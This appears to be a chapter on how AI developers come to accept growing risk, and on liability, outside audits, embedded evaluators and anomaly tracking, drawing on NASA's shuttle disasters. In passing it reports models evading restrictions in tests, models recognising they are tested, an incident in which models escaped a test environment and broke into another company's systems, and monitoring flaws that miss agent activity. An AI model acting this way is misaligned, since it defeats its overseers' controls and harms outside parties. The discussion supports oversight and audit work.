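In the earlier example of an early release worth $400 million, the company knew that it was adding a 1% chance of a $100 billion catastrophe. Suppose instead that its staff have seen several models misbehave in tests without any harm following, and that they sincerely put the chance at 1 in 100,000. Suppose also that courts are certain to hold the company liable and that it can pay the whole sum, which gives deterrence every advantage. The company then expects to pay

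*$100 billion × 1/100,000 = $1 million*

and it releases the model. If courts imposed a hundred times the harm, the expected cost would rise to $100 million, which is still only a quarter of the gain. The company is calculating correctly, but with the wrong number.

| Chance of catastrophe, as the company sees it | Expected cost under full liability | Penalty needed to stop the release |
|---|---|---|
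| 1 in 100 | $1 billion | over $40 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | $100 million | over $400 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | $10 million | over $4 trillion |
| 1 in 100,000 | $1 million | over $40 trillion |

The true danger is 1 in 100 in every row. Insurance or larger reserves would help when a company cannot pay for the harm it does, but they do nothing about a risk that looks normal.

Weil's punitive damages for near misses have the same weakness. If the staff also underestimate the 5% chance of a near miss by a factor of a thousand, they will put the expected cost of an $18 billion award at $900,000. An actual award might have more effect than the threat of one, because managers at other companies would learn from it that near misses happen.

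Managers don't calculate expected values like this. Vaughan cites research by James March and Zur Shapira, who found that managers rely on a few key values, pay particular attention to how bad an outcome could be, and take fewer risks when more is at stake. A penalty that would destroy the company might therefore worry them even if it were very unlikely. But they would first have to connect the penalty with the release in front of them, and people who have come to see a risk as normal are unlikely to do that.

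The argument is much weaker against penalties that don't depend on harm occurring. Suppose the law forbids releasing a model that scores above a set limit on a specified test, and a regulator is certain to fine violators $500 million. Managers who put the danger at 1 in 100,000 would still wait, because they know the score and the fine is larger than the gain from releasing. Such a rule works only if someone picks the right test and limit, and only if exceptions stay rare. NASA managers waived a formal constraint on launching with damaged O-rings for one flight after another.

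### Shuttle failure odds a thousandfold apart

Feynman's *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Challenger commission's report, describes a thousandfold disagreement inside NASA about the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew. Working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100, while management put it at 1 in 100,000. Feynman noted that at management's figure, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose one. The agency eventually lost two in 135 flights, so the engineers' estimate was close.

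Estimates for the main engines alone varied almost as much. The manufacturer's engineers estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that the engines would cause a mission to fail. Engineers at NASA's Marshall center said 1 in 300, and the managers they reported to said 1 in 100,000. An independent engineer who consulted for NASA thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable.

NASA had evidence against the low figures. Its range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature rockets, and that special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100 but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials replied that those rockets had carried no people, and that the probability of success for a crewed vehicle was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman couldn't tell whether they meant it was close to 1 or ought to be.

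Feynman also showed how people can reach a comforting number through steps that each sound reasonable. On one flight, hot gas had eroded an O-ring to a depth of a third of its radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when cut to a depth of a whole radius, so officials said the joint had "a safety factor of three". Feynman compared it to a bridge with a beam that cracks a third of the way through under the expected load. Engineers would call that a failed design, even though the bridge was still standing. The joint's designers had not meant the rings to erode at all, and nobody understood the erosion well enough to say it would stop at a third next time.

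Feynman left open whether the managers believed their own figure. They might have quoted it to reassure the government and protect their funding, or they might have been sincere, which he thought would show an almost incredible lack of communication with their engineers. A penalty for misleading Congress could have deterred managers who privately accepted the engineers' odds. But if they sincerely believed their own figure, they would have given any penalty for an accident only a thousandth of the weight that the engineers' odds implied.

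Feynman's figures also seem to conflict with Vaughan's finding that managers and engineers formed their belief about the boosters together. The two may be compatible, because an engineer can expect the whole vehicle to fail once in a hundred flights and still consider a particular joint acceptable. But if Feynman was right about the gap between managers' and engineers' estimates, the people with the power to stop a launch had the lowest estimates of the danger, and a legislature would normally direct penalties at those same people.

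### What studies of offenders have found

If Vaughan is right, penalties should deter people who know they are breaking a rule but have little effect on the behavior of those who don't. Most research on white-collar and corporate crime doesn't separate the two groups, so it tests her argument only indirectly.

*Wayward Governance* (Grabosky, 1989), a book about illegality in Australian government, describes 17 cases of official misconduct, only two of which showed careful calculation. They include the abuse of prisoners, illegal telephone tapping, water pollution by a local council and the contamination left by British nuclear tests. Grabosky writes that some arose from calculated intent or recklessness but most from negligence. He chose the cases to cover a broad range of agencies and victims, and he concedes a slight bias toward scandals, so two in 17 is not a reliable rate even for Australian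 government. Negligence also differs from normalized risk. An agency that is careless about a danger it could easily recognize might take more care if it had to pay for the damage.

*Corporate-Crime Deterrence and Corporate-Control Policies* (Simpson, 1992) reports interviews with 59 top and middle managers at three large American manufacturers about ethically questionable situations at work. The managers generally did not think in terms of deterrence. This is consistent with Vaughan's account, but also with deterrence having already succeeded. A manager whose employer banned talks with competitors after an earlier prosecution may never need to think about the penalty for price-fixing.

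Surveys by Raymond Paternoster and Sally Simpson come closer to testing deterrence. They used vignettes, short invented situations each involving a particular corporate offence. According to Vaughan, they found some sign of a deterrent effect in some situations. She objects that the researchers told respondents that the conduct was a violation and what they could gain or lose by it, which seldom happens at work. Respondents also did not face the pressures of a job they depended on. The surveys can show how people respond to a penalty once they recognize an offence, but not how often people at work would recognize one, which Vaughan's argument depends on.

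A larger study, *Specific Deterrence in a Sample of Offenders Convicted of White-Collar Crimes* (Weisburd, Waring and Chayet, 1995), followed 742 convicted people from seven US district courts for 126 months. It compared offenders who went to prison with similar offenders who did not, and found that prison did not reduce the likelihood of another arrest.

In a manuscript version of the study, Weisburd, Waring and Chayet (1994) describe how they estimated each offender's chance of going to prison from the details of the crime and the person's background, then compared imprisoned and non-imprisoned offenders with similar chances. The offenders had committed eight kinds of crime, including bribery, tax fraud, securities fraud and antitrust offences. Those who went to prison did slightly worse, but the differences were not statistically significant. More than half of the prison sentences were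 for six months or less, and the researchers suggest that prosecution and conviction may already have produced any deterrent effect.

This is good evidence that a short prison term adds little deterrence for someone already convicted, but poor evidence about companies, because the offenders were individuals, many in ordinary middle-class jobs. The study also did not measure how many people the threat of prison had kept from offending, which is the kind of deterrence that matters most for a company's release decision.

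Simpson and Koper (1992), in *Deterring Corporate Crime*, studied what kept companies that had broken the law from doing so again. They found some evidence, which they describe as not robust, that repeat offending fell after guilty verdicts and after legislators raised penalties from misdemeanours to felonies. The characteristics of a company's industry had a much stronger effect. This could be because companies absorb their industry's idea of normal conduct. But some industries may simply offer more profit from breaking the law, so the result doesn't show whether companies saw the risk as normal or calculated that it was worth taking.

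These findings do not overturn Shimshack and Ward's evidence that fines deterred paper mills, whose managers would almost certainly notice a violation. Vaughan also cites a later review by Grabosky, which describes cases where regulators' punitive approach reduced compliance. Together, the studies suggest that penalties can work on companies but that their effect varies greatly with the setting. None of them measured whether the effect disappears when people regard the conduct as normal.

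In a later book, Simpson concludes that punishment alone will not produce enough compliance. She thinks cooperation works best with most corporate offenders but wants penalties to back it up, because some managers respond mainly to what they personally stand to gain or lose. In *What Works?*, Schell-Busey (2016) also favours a mixture of methods.

### Making the company pay for what its staff overlook

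Vaughan's argument is about what people perceive, but liability usually falls on a company, whose directors, investors and insurers may see the risk differently from the test team. Under strict liability, the company pays for a catastrophe even if its staff were sure the model was safe, so its directors have a reason to spend money checking whether the staff are wrong. Negligence gives them less reason, because a company that followed its industry's usual practice might persuade a court that it took enough care, even if the whole industry has come to accept the same risk.

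In the example, suppose the company is fully liable and can pay, and its directors trust their staff's figure of 1 in 100,000 but see a 10% chance that the true figure is 1 in 100. Without more information, the company would release the model, because its expected damages are about $101 million and its gain is $400 million. If a reliable check confirmed the higher risk, the company would wait, giving up $400 million to avoid $1 billion in expected damages. That would leave it $600 million better off. Because there is a 10% chance of that result, the check is worth up to $60 million to the company.

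This is a serious answer to Vaughan, because the directors can be almost sure the model is safe and still find an expensive check worthwhile. But if they have no doubt, they will pay nothing for one. The answer also fails for the company in the original example, which released the model even though it knew the risk was 1 in 100. A bad result from the check could not change its decision, so the check would be worth buying only if it might also reveal a cheap fix.

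Whatever a company finds may also be used against it. In *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, the legal scholars Arlen and Kraakman (1997) argue that strict liability is usually the best way to get a company to prevent wrongdoing by its employees, for example by changing how it pays managers or by requiring a second person to approve a decision. The company knows more than a court about which measures will work, and the court only has to set the penalty. They make an exception for monitoring, investigating and reporting, because these also make it more likely that the authorities will learn of the wrongs that still occur.

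Arlen and Kraakman give an example. Without monitoring, five employees break the law, and the authorities detect one wrong in five. With monitoring, only three do, but the authorities detect half of the wrongs. If each detected wrong costs the company $10 million, it expects to pay

- without monitoring: 5 × 1/5 × $10 million = $10 million
- with monitoring: 3 × 1/2 × $10 million = $15 million, plus the cost of the monitoring.

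The company does better by not monitoring, although monitoring would prevent two wrongs. Raising the penalty strengthens the incentive not to monitor. At $100 million for each detected wrong, monitoring would add $50 million to the company's expected liability instead of $5 million.

The outcome depends on how much monitoring reduces wrongs and how much it raises the chance of detection. In another of their examples, monitoring reduces the wrongs from five to two and raises the chance of detection only to one in three. The company's expected liability then falls from $10 million to about $6.7 million, so it would pay up to $3.3 million for monitoring. That is still less than the monitoring is worth to society, because the higher chance of detection offsets part of what the company saves by committing fewer wrongs.

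A firm that keeps records risks creating evidence against itself. Arlen and Kraakman mention a securities firm, Princeton Newport, whose trading records first led the government to suspect an employee of illegal trading. The government later found evidence against the firm in the firm's own documents and recordings of traders' phone calls.

Arlen and Kraakman mainly analyze deliberate wrongdoing by employees, though they think the basic structure of their analysis also applies to unintentional harm under strict liability. They note that when a company's responsibility is clear anyway, an internal inquiry into who was at fault does not raise its expected liability. By the same reasoning, strict liability should encourage an AI developer to test for a disaster that everyone would trace to its model. But it might discourage the developer from looking for thousands of small frauds committed with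 the model's help, if only its own logs could connect them to the model. Even after an obvious disaster, a worrying test result could support a claim for punitive damages.

Arlen and Kraakman would make the penalty depend on whether the company looked for problems. If a company escapes liability by monitoring properly, it no longer has a reason to avoid finding them. But it also stops paying for the harm it still causes, so it has too little reason to prevent that harm or to do less of the dangerous activity. Arlen and Kraakman therefore prefer a composite regime, in which the company faces a high penalty that falls if it has monitored, investigated and reported as the law requires. Even the reduced penalty equals the harm divided by the chance of detection, so that on average the company pays for all the harm it does. In 1997 they thought that neither the federal sentencing guidelines for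 companies nor the privileges many states gave to environmental audits met this standard.

A composite regime would help with normalized risk only if courts or regulators could define proper monitoring and the people doing it could recognize the problem. NASA had good reason to prevent an accident, since it would lose a crew, a vehicle and months of flights. It also employed reviewers whose job was to attack the engineers' analysis, yet they came to accept the engineers' view. Strict liability can give directors a reason to pay for a search for risks, but the people they hire may judge those risks the same way their own staff do.

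A newer defence of liability, Arlen and Kornhauser's *Battle for our Souls* (2022), accepts that people make most decisions intuitively instead of by calculation. It argues that the law can deter by expressing society's condemnation as well as by imposing sanctions. ProMarket reports that Arlen and Kornhauser consider sanctions necessary to make legal norms effective. If they are right, a well-publicized judgment could change what people in an industry regard as normal, a possibility that Vaughan's argument largely excludes. This seems most promising for conduct that people can easily recognize, such as price-fixing. A judgment would probably do less to change how a test team interprets an ambiguous result.

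### Successors, fines and accountability

Prosecutors can also charge the individuals responsible, but Vaughan objects that the people who replace those individuals inherit the same situation. If a court punished the executive who approved the $400 million release, the next executive might be more cautious for a while, but fear of punishment would not help them identify which test result to worry about.

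Personal liability may also be a weaker deterrent than it seems for executives who do weigh the consequences. An analysis in ProMarket found that a company can offset the liability by giving a manager a larger equity stake, which costs shareholders less than they gain.

Vaughan adds that fines can increase the competitive pressure that helped cause the violation. Research has repeatedly found that top managers respond to competition by setting goals that push lower-level employees to break rules. For instance, cutting staff without lowering production targets puts more pressure on the remaining employees. A fine could create similar pressure at an AI developer and lead it to rush its next model to market, most plausibly if the fine is large and the developer is short of money. Vaughan doesn't estimate how often this happens, and the paper mills Shimshack and Ward studied polluted less after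 a fine, so it is better treated as a risk than as the usual result.

She still thinks punishment is appropriate for holding people accountable, but she worries that once someone has been punished, regulators and the public will think the problem is solved. She would also have inspectors who visit often keep the power to impose penalties, even though they rarely use it, because the threat helps persuade managers and workers to comply.

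## How independent outside review works

Outside review can help with a risk that insiders have come to accept as normal, because an outsider starts with a different idea of what is normal. A board of directors that doubts its own staff can pay for a second opinion, but that opinion adds little if the reviewers learned what to worry about in the same place as the staff.

At the invented company whose models keep getting around a restriction in tests, staff compare each new rate with the previous model's and find the increase small. A reviewer who arrives for the fifth model can read all five sets of test logs in a week and compare the latest rate with the first. Vaughan thought NASA's engineers might have changed their minds if the O-ring damage had appeared all at once, as it does to a newcomer reading the file.

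An outside reviewer starts with no earlier decisions to defend. An engineer who approved four releases and objects to the fifth may have to explain why she approved the others. Outside reviewers lose some of this advantage once they have approved a model themselves.

Finally, an outside reviewer can contradict the company in public, which an employee probably could not do. A junior tester with doubts has to persuade a manager, and if she fails, nobody else may hear of them. In May 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, published a review arguing that Anthropic's risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI speeding up AI research (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about use of the model, which METR considered little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, its framing and the level of detail in its questions.

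### The steps of a review

In banking and nuclear power, the law gives inspectors a right of entry, but frontier AI developers mostly choose whether to be reviewed and by whom. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), outside evaluations typically happen when a company opts in, or commissions and pays for them. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but even an unpaid evaluator needs the company's goodwill to be invited back. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* also notes that companies have provided access and tokens (the units they use to measure model usage).

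The company and the reviewer then agree on what access the reviewer will have. With black-box access, a reviewer can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigned to each word. White-box access lets the reviewer inspect everything inside the model, including its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. A reviewer may also need documents, logs and conversations with staff.

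More access helps auditors, but how much depends on what they are checking. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to carry out three auditing tasks while varying the access, the number of queries and the computing power. Extra queries and computing power helped more than access in estimating whether a model treated two groups differently. Access was decisive in catching a developer passing off the model's response to one input as its response to another. In the third task, detecting lies told by four large language models, access to one layer of a model's internal activity made a large difference and deeper access added little. The first two tasks used small models built for the experiment, so the results are a better guide to the kind of trade-off than to its size at a frontier developer.

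The next step is choosing what to test. If the company writes the list of questions, the reviewer adopts the company's idea of what could go wrong, and the list will omit any risks its writers have stopped noticing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors choose their own methods and measures and widen the inquiry if they find something unexpected.

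The full findings may go to the board, senior executives and sometimes a regulator, while the public gets a summary or a redacted version. Sending them to the board can help counter structural secrecy, because directors get an account that has not passed through the work group. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends that evaluators keep editorial control and state whether any redaction affects their conclusions.

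The last step is to decide whether the findings can hold up a release. American drug regulators gained the power to keep a medicine off the market after a toxic preparation of sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 1937. AI evaluators' agreements with companies give them no comparable power. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that nine of twelve companies' policies set conditions for halting a deployment, but these are the companies' own commitments. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to take serious concerns to a senior safety employee, then to the board or a similar body, and eventually to a government agency if other mechanisms fail. An evaluator who has to persuade one of them to act needs to report well before the launch date.

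### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues published the most detailed plan for such reviews in January 2026. In frontier AI auditing, as they define it, third parties rigorously check a developer's systems, practices, and claims about safety and security, using deep but secure access to non-public information. The several dozen contributors include Weil, who also proposes punitive damages for near misses, and staff of METR and Apollo Research, who might carry out these audits.

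The proposal has four assurance levels, which indicate how much the auditor could check and how much it took on the company's word.

| Level | Time and rough cost | What the auditor works from | What the auditor takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | API (remote black-box) access to several versions of one system, the model's written reasoning, some internal documents | Most of what the company says, including that its practice matches its documents |
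| 2: moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Grey-box access, samples of training logs, decision records, past incidents, interviews across departments | That the samples are representative and nobody is actively deceiving the auditor |
| 3: high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models, continuous monitoring, any record or employee | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
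| 4: very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections, several separate teams | That nobody has an evasion technique unknown to the system's designers |

At level 1, an auditor might report that after three weeks of testing it found no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. Such an audit can catch dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, or an obvious gap between a company's policy and its documents. It may miss abilities that only skilled prompting brings out.

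At level 2, the auditor reruns a sample of the company's evaluations, checks that the tested model is the one customers receive, and compares release checklists and escalation logs with what staff say happens. This can expose sloppy work, cherry-picked results and policies nobody follows, but it can miss a problem in a system the auditor did not sample.

Brundage and colleagues warn that neither level 1 nor level 2 is likely to detect deliberate fraud. This matters less for normalized risk, because the people involved don't think they have anything to hide. But level 1 relies on the company's own statements, and a team that has come to accept a risk will sincerely describe it as acceptable. Level 2 is the first level where auditors rely mainly on evidence they gathered themselves, so it is probably the lowest that suits the problem. The proposal recommends level 1 as a minimum for all frontier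 AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

### Why the proposal audits the company as well as the model

Even an accurate audit of one model can give a wrong picture of the company's overall safety. The public version of a model may be well controlled while staff use a more capable one internally with broader permissions. A company may change a filter or add a tool after the audit, so the findings no longer describe what customers use. Components that are safe separately may be unsafe together, for example when software lets a model take many actions in a row. Thieves may also be able to copy the model's weights from a poorly protected research server, even if the public service is well protected.

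Brundage and colleagues want lead auditors to examine a company's computing hardware and governance as well as its models. The auditors would ask who is responsible for each decision, how staff produce the safety documents, and what incentives those staff face.

Governance records are especially useful for finding normalized risk. A test may show that a new model evades a restriction in 4% of trials. To find out whether the company would have refused to release a model with that rate two years earlier, an auditor needs the earlier release decisions and the reasons staff gave for them.

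### Why the top two levels are out of reach

A level 3 auditor has to know about every major training run, including any the company has not mentioned. One method is compute accounting, in which auditors track how a company used its computing power and look for use they cannot explain. Brundage and colleagues say this is technically hard to do well. Auditors would also need to examine valuable models without being able to leak them, and without the company watching their tests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has worked with Anthropic to try one system that offers both protections, but only on small models not in commercial use.

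Level 3 also needs institutions that did not exist when the proposal appeared. Several accredited auditors would work under long contracts, paid by someone other than the company, and an oversight body would inspect their audits.

Level 4 borrows from arms control verification, where each side assumes the other may cheat. Inspectors would test the chips for tampering, destroying some samples, and separate teams would check the same claims without relying on each other's tools. Brundage and colleagues thought level 3 might be possible by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027 if significant investment began soon. Those dates now look optimistic, since in November 2026 evaluators were still starting pilots that would last a few months.

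### What outside evaluators got in 2026

According to Brundage and colleagues, most evaluators at the end of 2025 had the same access as ordinary users, and only a few got early access to a model. Some government institutes had tried deeper access, including to internal documents and models' written reasoning. METR's October 2025 review of Anthropic's own report on sabotage risk came close to the proposal's idea of an audit. METR received internal materials and written answers, and interviewed key employees. Brundage and colleagues count the review among the first level 1 audits.

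Evaluators had usually tested the final version of a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late and too narrow. A model can do damage inside the company long before customers get it, and the risk depends partly on how the company monitors the model and responds to warnings. Models may also recognise that they are being tested. A test of the finished product could not have prevented the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models escaped a restricted test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

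During 2026, companies began to let evaluators examine more of their internal systems. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. Some evaluators then began working in the companies' offices, with employee-like access to systems, staff and documents. Charnock and colleagues call these embedded assessments. The table compares these approaches with a more traditional test before release.

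| Start in 2026 | Company | Evaluators and time | What they could examine | A limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Anthropic | One person from METR, three weeks | Part of the system that monitors AI agents inside the company | Narrow scope |
| June | OpenAI | METR, before the release of GPT-5.6 Sol | Two versions through an API, raw reasoning, answers to a questionnaire | OpenAI had to approve the published account |
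| July | OpenAI | Three researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, six days | Records of the agents in the Hugging Face incident | Seven agreed questions; no access to the main model involved |
| October | OpenAI | One person each from METR and Redwood Research, three weeks | The system that monitors agents for misaligned behaviour | Narrow scope |
| October | Anthropic | Six people from METR, ongoing | Employee-like access | Anthropic may redact non-public information |
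| November | OpenAI | Six people from Apollo Research, four months | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and staff | Restrictions on publishing what staff say |

In the March exercise, METR had time and internal access, and it found several weaknesses that Anthropic had not known about. One was a flaw that could cause Anthropic's monitoring to miss some agents' activity. METR thought the flaw would be very hard to spot without detailed knowledge of the company's infrastructure, so a reviewer using only the public product would probably have missed it. METR and Redwood Research also found new weaknesses when they stress-tested OpenAI's monitoring in October.

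The inquiry into the Hugging Face incident was much more constrained. Goyal and colleagues write that it was the only external investigation and that OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report. The researchers obtained a fuller set of transcripts after questioning the first set. But they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which Charnock and colleagues describe as often unreliable.

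Evaluators have gained more freedom to publish, with exceptions. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. In October, Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the company has no veto over the conclusions. Yet in November, METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could help other developers. METR could state its main conclusions and describe the effect of the redactions, but readers have to trust its judgment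 about evidence they can't see.

OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research limits what Apollo can publish from conversations with employees, which can be important evidence of normalized risk. Apollo may publish this information only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). An offhand remark that everyone ignores a certain alarm might be the best sign that a team has come to accept a risk, and it could be hard to prove any other way. Apollo can at least report that OpenAI declined to confirm something, and OpenAI cannot demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreement but thinks it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

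Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter. That would give evaluators time to learn how the company works, but they could also lose their outside perspective. An evaluator who spends a year hearing the company's engineers say which alarms are false may come to agree with them. Companies could reduce this risk by rotating evaluators, or by pairing a permanent team with occasional visitors who have not read the team's earlier reports.

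### Randomly assigned workplace inspections

The best evidence that inspection can reduce harm comes from ordinary workplaces. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) studied a California programme that randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. No comparable experiment has measured whether outside review makes AI releases safer.

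The effect of inspections is usually hard to measure because regulators tend to visit a workplace after an accident or a complaint, when its injury rate is unusually high and would probably fall anyway. Levine, Toffel and Johnson avoided this problem by comparing 409 workplaces that the state had picked at random for inspection with 409 similar ones that it could have picked but did not. Injury rates fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. They found no sign that inspection reduced employment, sales or the companies' chances of survival.

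This is strong evidence that inspection helped, but it doesn't show why. California's inspectors can fine employers, so the visits combined outside review with the threat of a fine. Inspections had much less effect than fines at the paper mills that Shimshack and Ward studied, but those mills already measured their own discharges, so an inspector could tell them little they didn't know. A factory manager who has stopped noticing an unguarded machine may learn more from a visit.

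AI evaluators have a harder job than workplace inspectors, who know from long experience what an unsafe ladder looks like and check it against a written standard. The effect of outside review on catastrophes would also be hard to measure, because there would be too few of them.

### NASA's review panels

NASA had extensive reviews before the Challenger disaster. Before every flight, the engineers responsible for each part of the shuttle defended their work at a series of Flight Readiness Reviews, starting with the contractor and ending with NASA's top managers. The meetings were deliberately adversarial, and reviewers from outside the work group attacked the data and reasoning and sent engineers away to do more analysis if they weren't satisfied. NASA also had internal safety staff and the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, a group of outside experts that Congress created after a fire killed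 three Apollo astronauts in 1967.

The shuttle had about 60 million parts, so no panel could investigate them all for itself. In Vaughan's account, reviewers could find a weak calculation on a chart about the O-rings, but they relied on the work group for evidence and couldn't independently conclude that the joint was unsafe. Their criticism led the engineers to run more tests and present a better argument for flying. Once the engineers had defended that argument under hostile questioning, everyone had more reason to believe it. The presentations also became shorter at each stage, so the most senior reviewers saw the least detail.

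The same could happen to an evaluator who reads a developer's safety report and asks for better support for each claim. The company may write a more rigorous report next time without reconsidering whether the risk was acceptable. Evaluators who can test the model themselves and read the raw logs are better placed than NASA's panels were, but they still depend on the company to tell them which of its many systems and millions of records are worth examining.

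### The loss of Columbia

After the Challenger disaster, the presidential commission recommended a safety office independent of the shuttle program, with a head who would report directly to NASA's administrator. NASA created the office in 1986, but it did not prevent the loss of Columbia and its crew of seven on 1 February 2003.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board published its report in August 2003. It found that foam had struck the left wing during launch and made a hole in its heat shield, and that NASA's organizational culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam did. During the flight, engineers had asked for photographs of the wing from orbit, but managers did not pursue them. The managers had seen foam strikes before and expected at most repairs between flights. The engineers had to prove that the shuttle was in danger, which they could not do without photographs.

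The safety office created after Challenger did little to correct this. The board found that headquarters could set safety policy but had no direct authority over the shuttle's safety staff. Those staff depended for their funding on the program they were supposed to check. Safety representatives attended the management meetings during Columbia's last flight but did not press the engineers' concerns.

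The board recommended an independent technical authority, funded directly by headquarters, with no responsibility for cost or schedule. It would set the shuttle's technical standards, and only it could grant waivers from them. It would also analyze hazards and trends itself, decide which events counted as anomalies, and independently verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. Under this plan, the manager who kept waiving the launch constraint on Challenger's boosters would have had to request each waiver from someone who wasn't responsible for the launch schedule.

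The proposed authority would still have belonged to NASA, and many of its engineers would probably have come from the same centres and learned the same habits. But unlike the earlier panels, it would have had its own evidence and the power to stop a flight. When the shuttle flew again in July 2005, another large piece of foam came off the tank but missed the vehicle. NASA did not launch another shuttle for almost a year. The memory of Columbia may explain that decision just as well as any change in who had the authority to make it.

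## Tracking anomalies and getting information out of the organization

After the Columbia disaster, investigators proposed an independent authority that would decide for itself which events counted as anomalies. That power matters because even independent reviewers can miss a gradual change if they consider one flight or one AI release at a time and each step looks reasonable.

### How a limit on each step permits a large change

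Suppose an AI developer tests how often its models get around a restriction, and allows each new model to do up to 20% worse than the last one it accepted. The model it accepted first got around the restriction in 10% of test runs. If every later release uses its full allowance, the rate after *n* releases is

*10% × 1.2ⁿ*

| Release | Highest rate allowed | Increase since the first model | With a fixed limit of 15% |
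|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 20% | Released |
| 2 | 14.4% | 44% | Released |
| 3 | 17.3% | 73% | Stopped |
| 4 | 20.7% | 107% | Stopped |
| 5 | 24.9% | 149% | Stopped |

After five releases the rate is about 25%, even though every release has followed the rule. After ten it would be 62%. A fixed limit of 15% would block the third release.

Chance variation makes the single steps even harder to notice. If the developer runs the test 200 times, a rise from 10% to 12% means 24 evasions instead of 20, which could easily be luck. Staff who compare each model only with the one before it may be right each time that the difference proves nothing, even though a rise from 20 evasions to about 50 over several models would be hard to explain by luck.

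NASA's standard for the shuttle's boosters shifted in much the same way. At a hearing of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, a member suggested to Lawrence Mulloy, the booster project manager, that his criteria for flight had risen along with the O-ring erosion. Mulloy agreed, at least about a flight on which a primary seal had failed. The commission found that NASA tracked only anomalies "outside the data base" of earlier flights. Each flight that returned with damage added to that database, so similar damage on the next flight no longer stood out.

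A fixed limit can also be wrong. The developer might discover that half the evasions it counted were faults in the test, which would be a good reason to change the limit. But changing it should be a separate decision, made by someone who is not responsible for the launch date and who can see every score since the first model.

### The missing chart

On the night before the Challenger launch, the engineers who opposed it argued that cold made the O-rings less safe. The participants in the discussion compared temperatures only for flights with O-ring damage. Joint temperatures on those flights ranged from 53°F to 75°F with no obvious pattern, so damage seemed about as likely on a warm day as on a cold one.

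The missing information was in the data from the flights without damage. After the accident, the two investigators who were not engineers included those flights in their analysis, and the pattern was clear.

| Temperature of the joints | Flights | Flights with O-ring damage |
|---|---|---|
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |

If temperature had made no difference, there would have been about a 1 in 300 chance that the four coldest flights were all among the seven with damage. This figure overstates the evidence a little, because the cutoff between warm and cold was chosen after seeing the data. Still, Vaughan thinks such a chart would have stopped the launch.

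Engineers had already suspected that cold was a problem. After a flight at 53°F in January 1985, an 18-page briefing noted that the low temperature had made gas more likely to leak past a seal, but concluded that the condition was acceptable. For NASA's top-level review, someone cut the briefing to a one-page chart that did not mention temperature. Each review covered whether the next flight was acceptable, and nobody had the job of comparing all the flights.

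NASA kept a similarly incomplete record of foam strikes, the problem that later destroyed Columbia. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003), its problem database included only the strikes that officials had declared in-flight anomalies, which masked the trend. An AI developer would repeat the mistake if it logged only the runs in which a model misbehaved. To learn whether misbehaviour is more common on long tasks, for instance, it would also need to know how many long tasks went well.

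### What an anomaly record needs

To catch drift, a developer needs to record a prediction before each test, log every departure from it, keep the baseline fixed, have someone outside the team analyse the whole series, and set a rule for reopening past approvals. NASA did some of this, but not in a way that could stop a flight.

In March 1984, an analysis predicted that a space shuttle O-ring would erode by at most 0.090 inches, and a laboratory test showed that a ring would still seal with 0.095 inches missing. Engineers later lowered the predicted maximum to 0.070 inches, but a flight in April 1985 came back with 0.171 inches of erosion. The presentation to NASA's top-level review before a later flight did not mention that this was more than twice the prediction. An AI developer's testers could avoid this by writing down, before they run a test, both the failure rate they expect and the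 rate at which they would halt the release.

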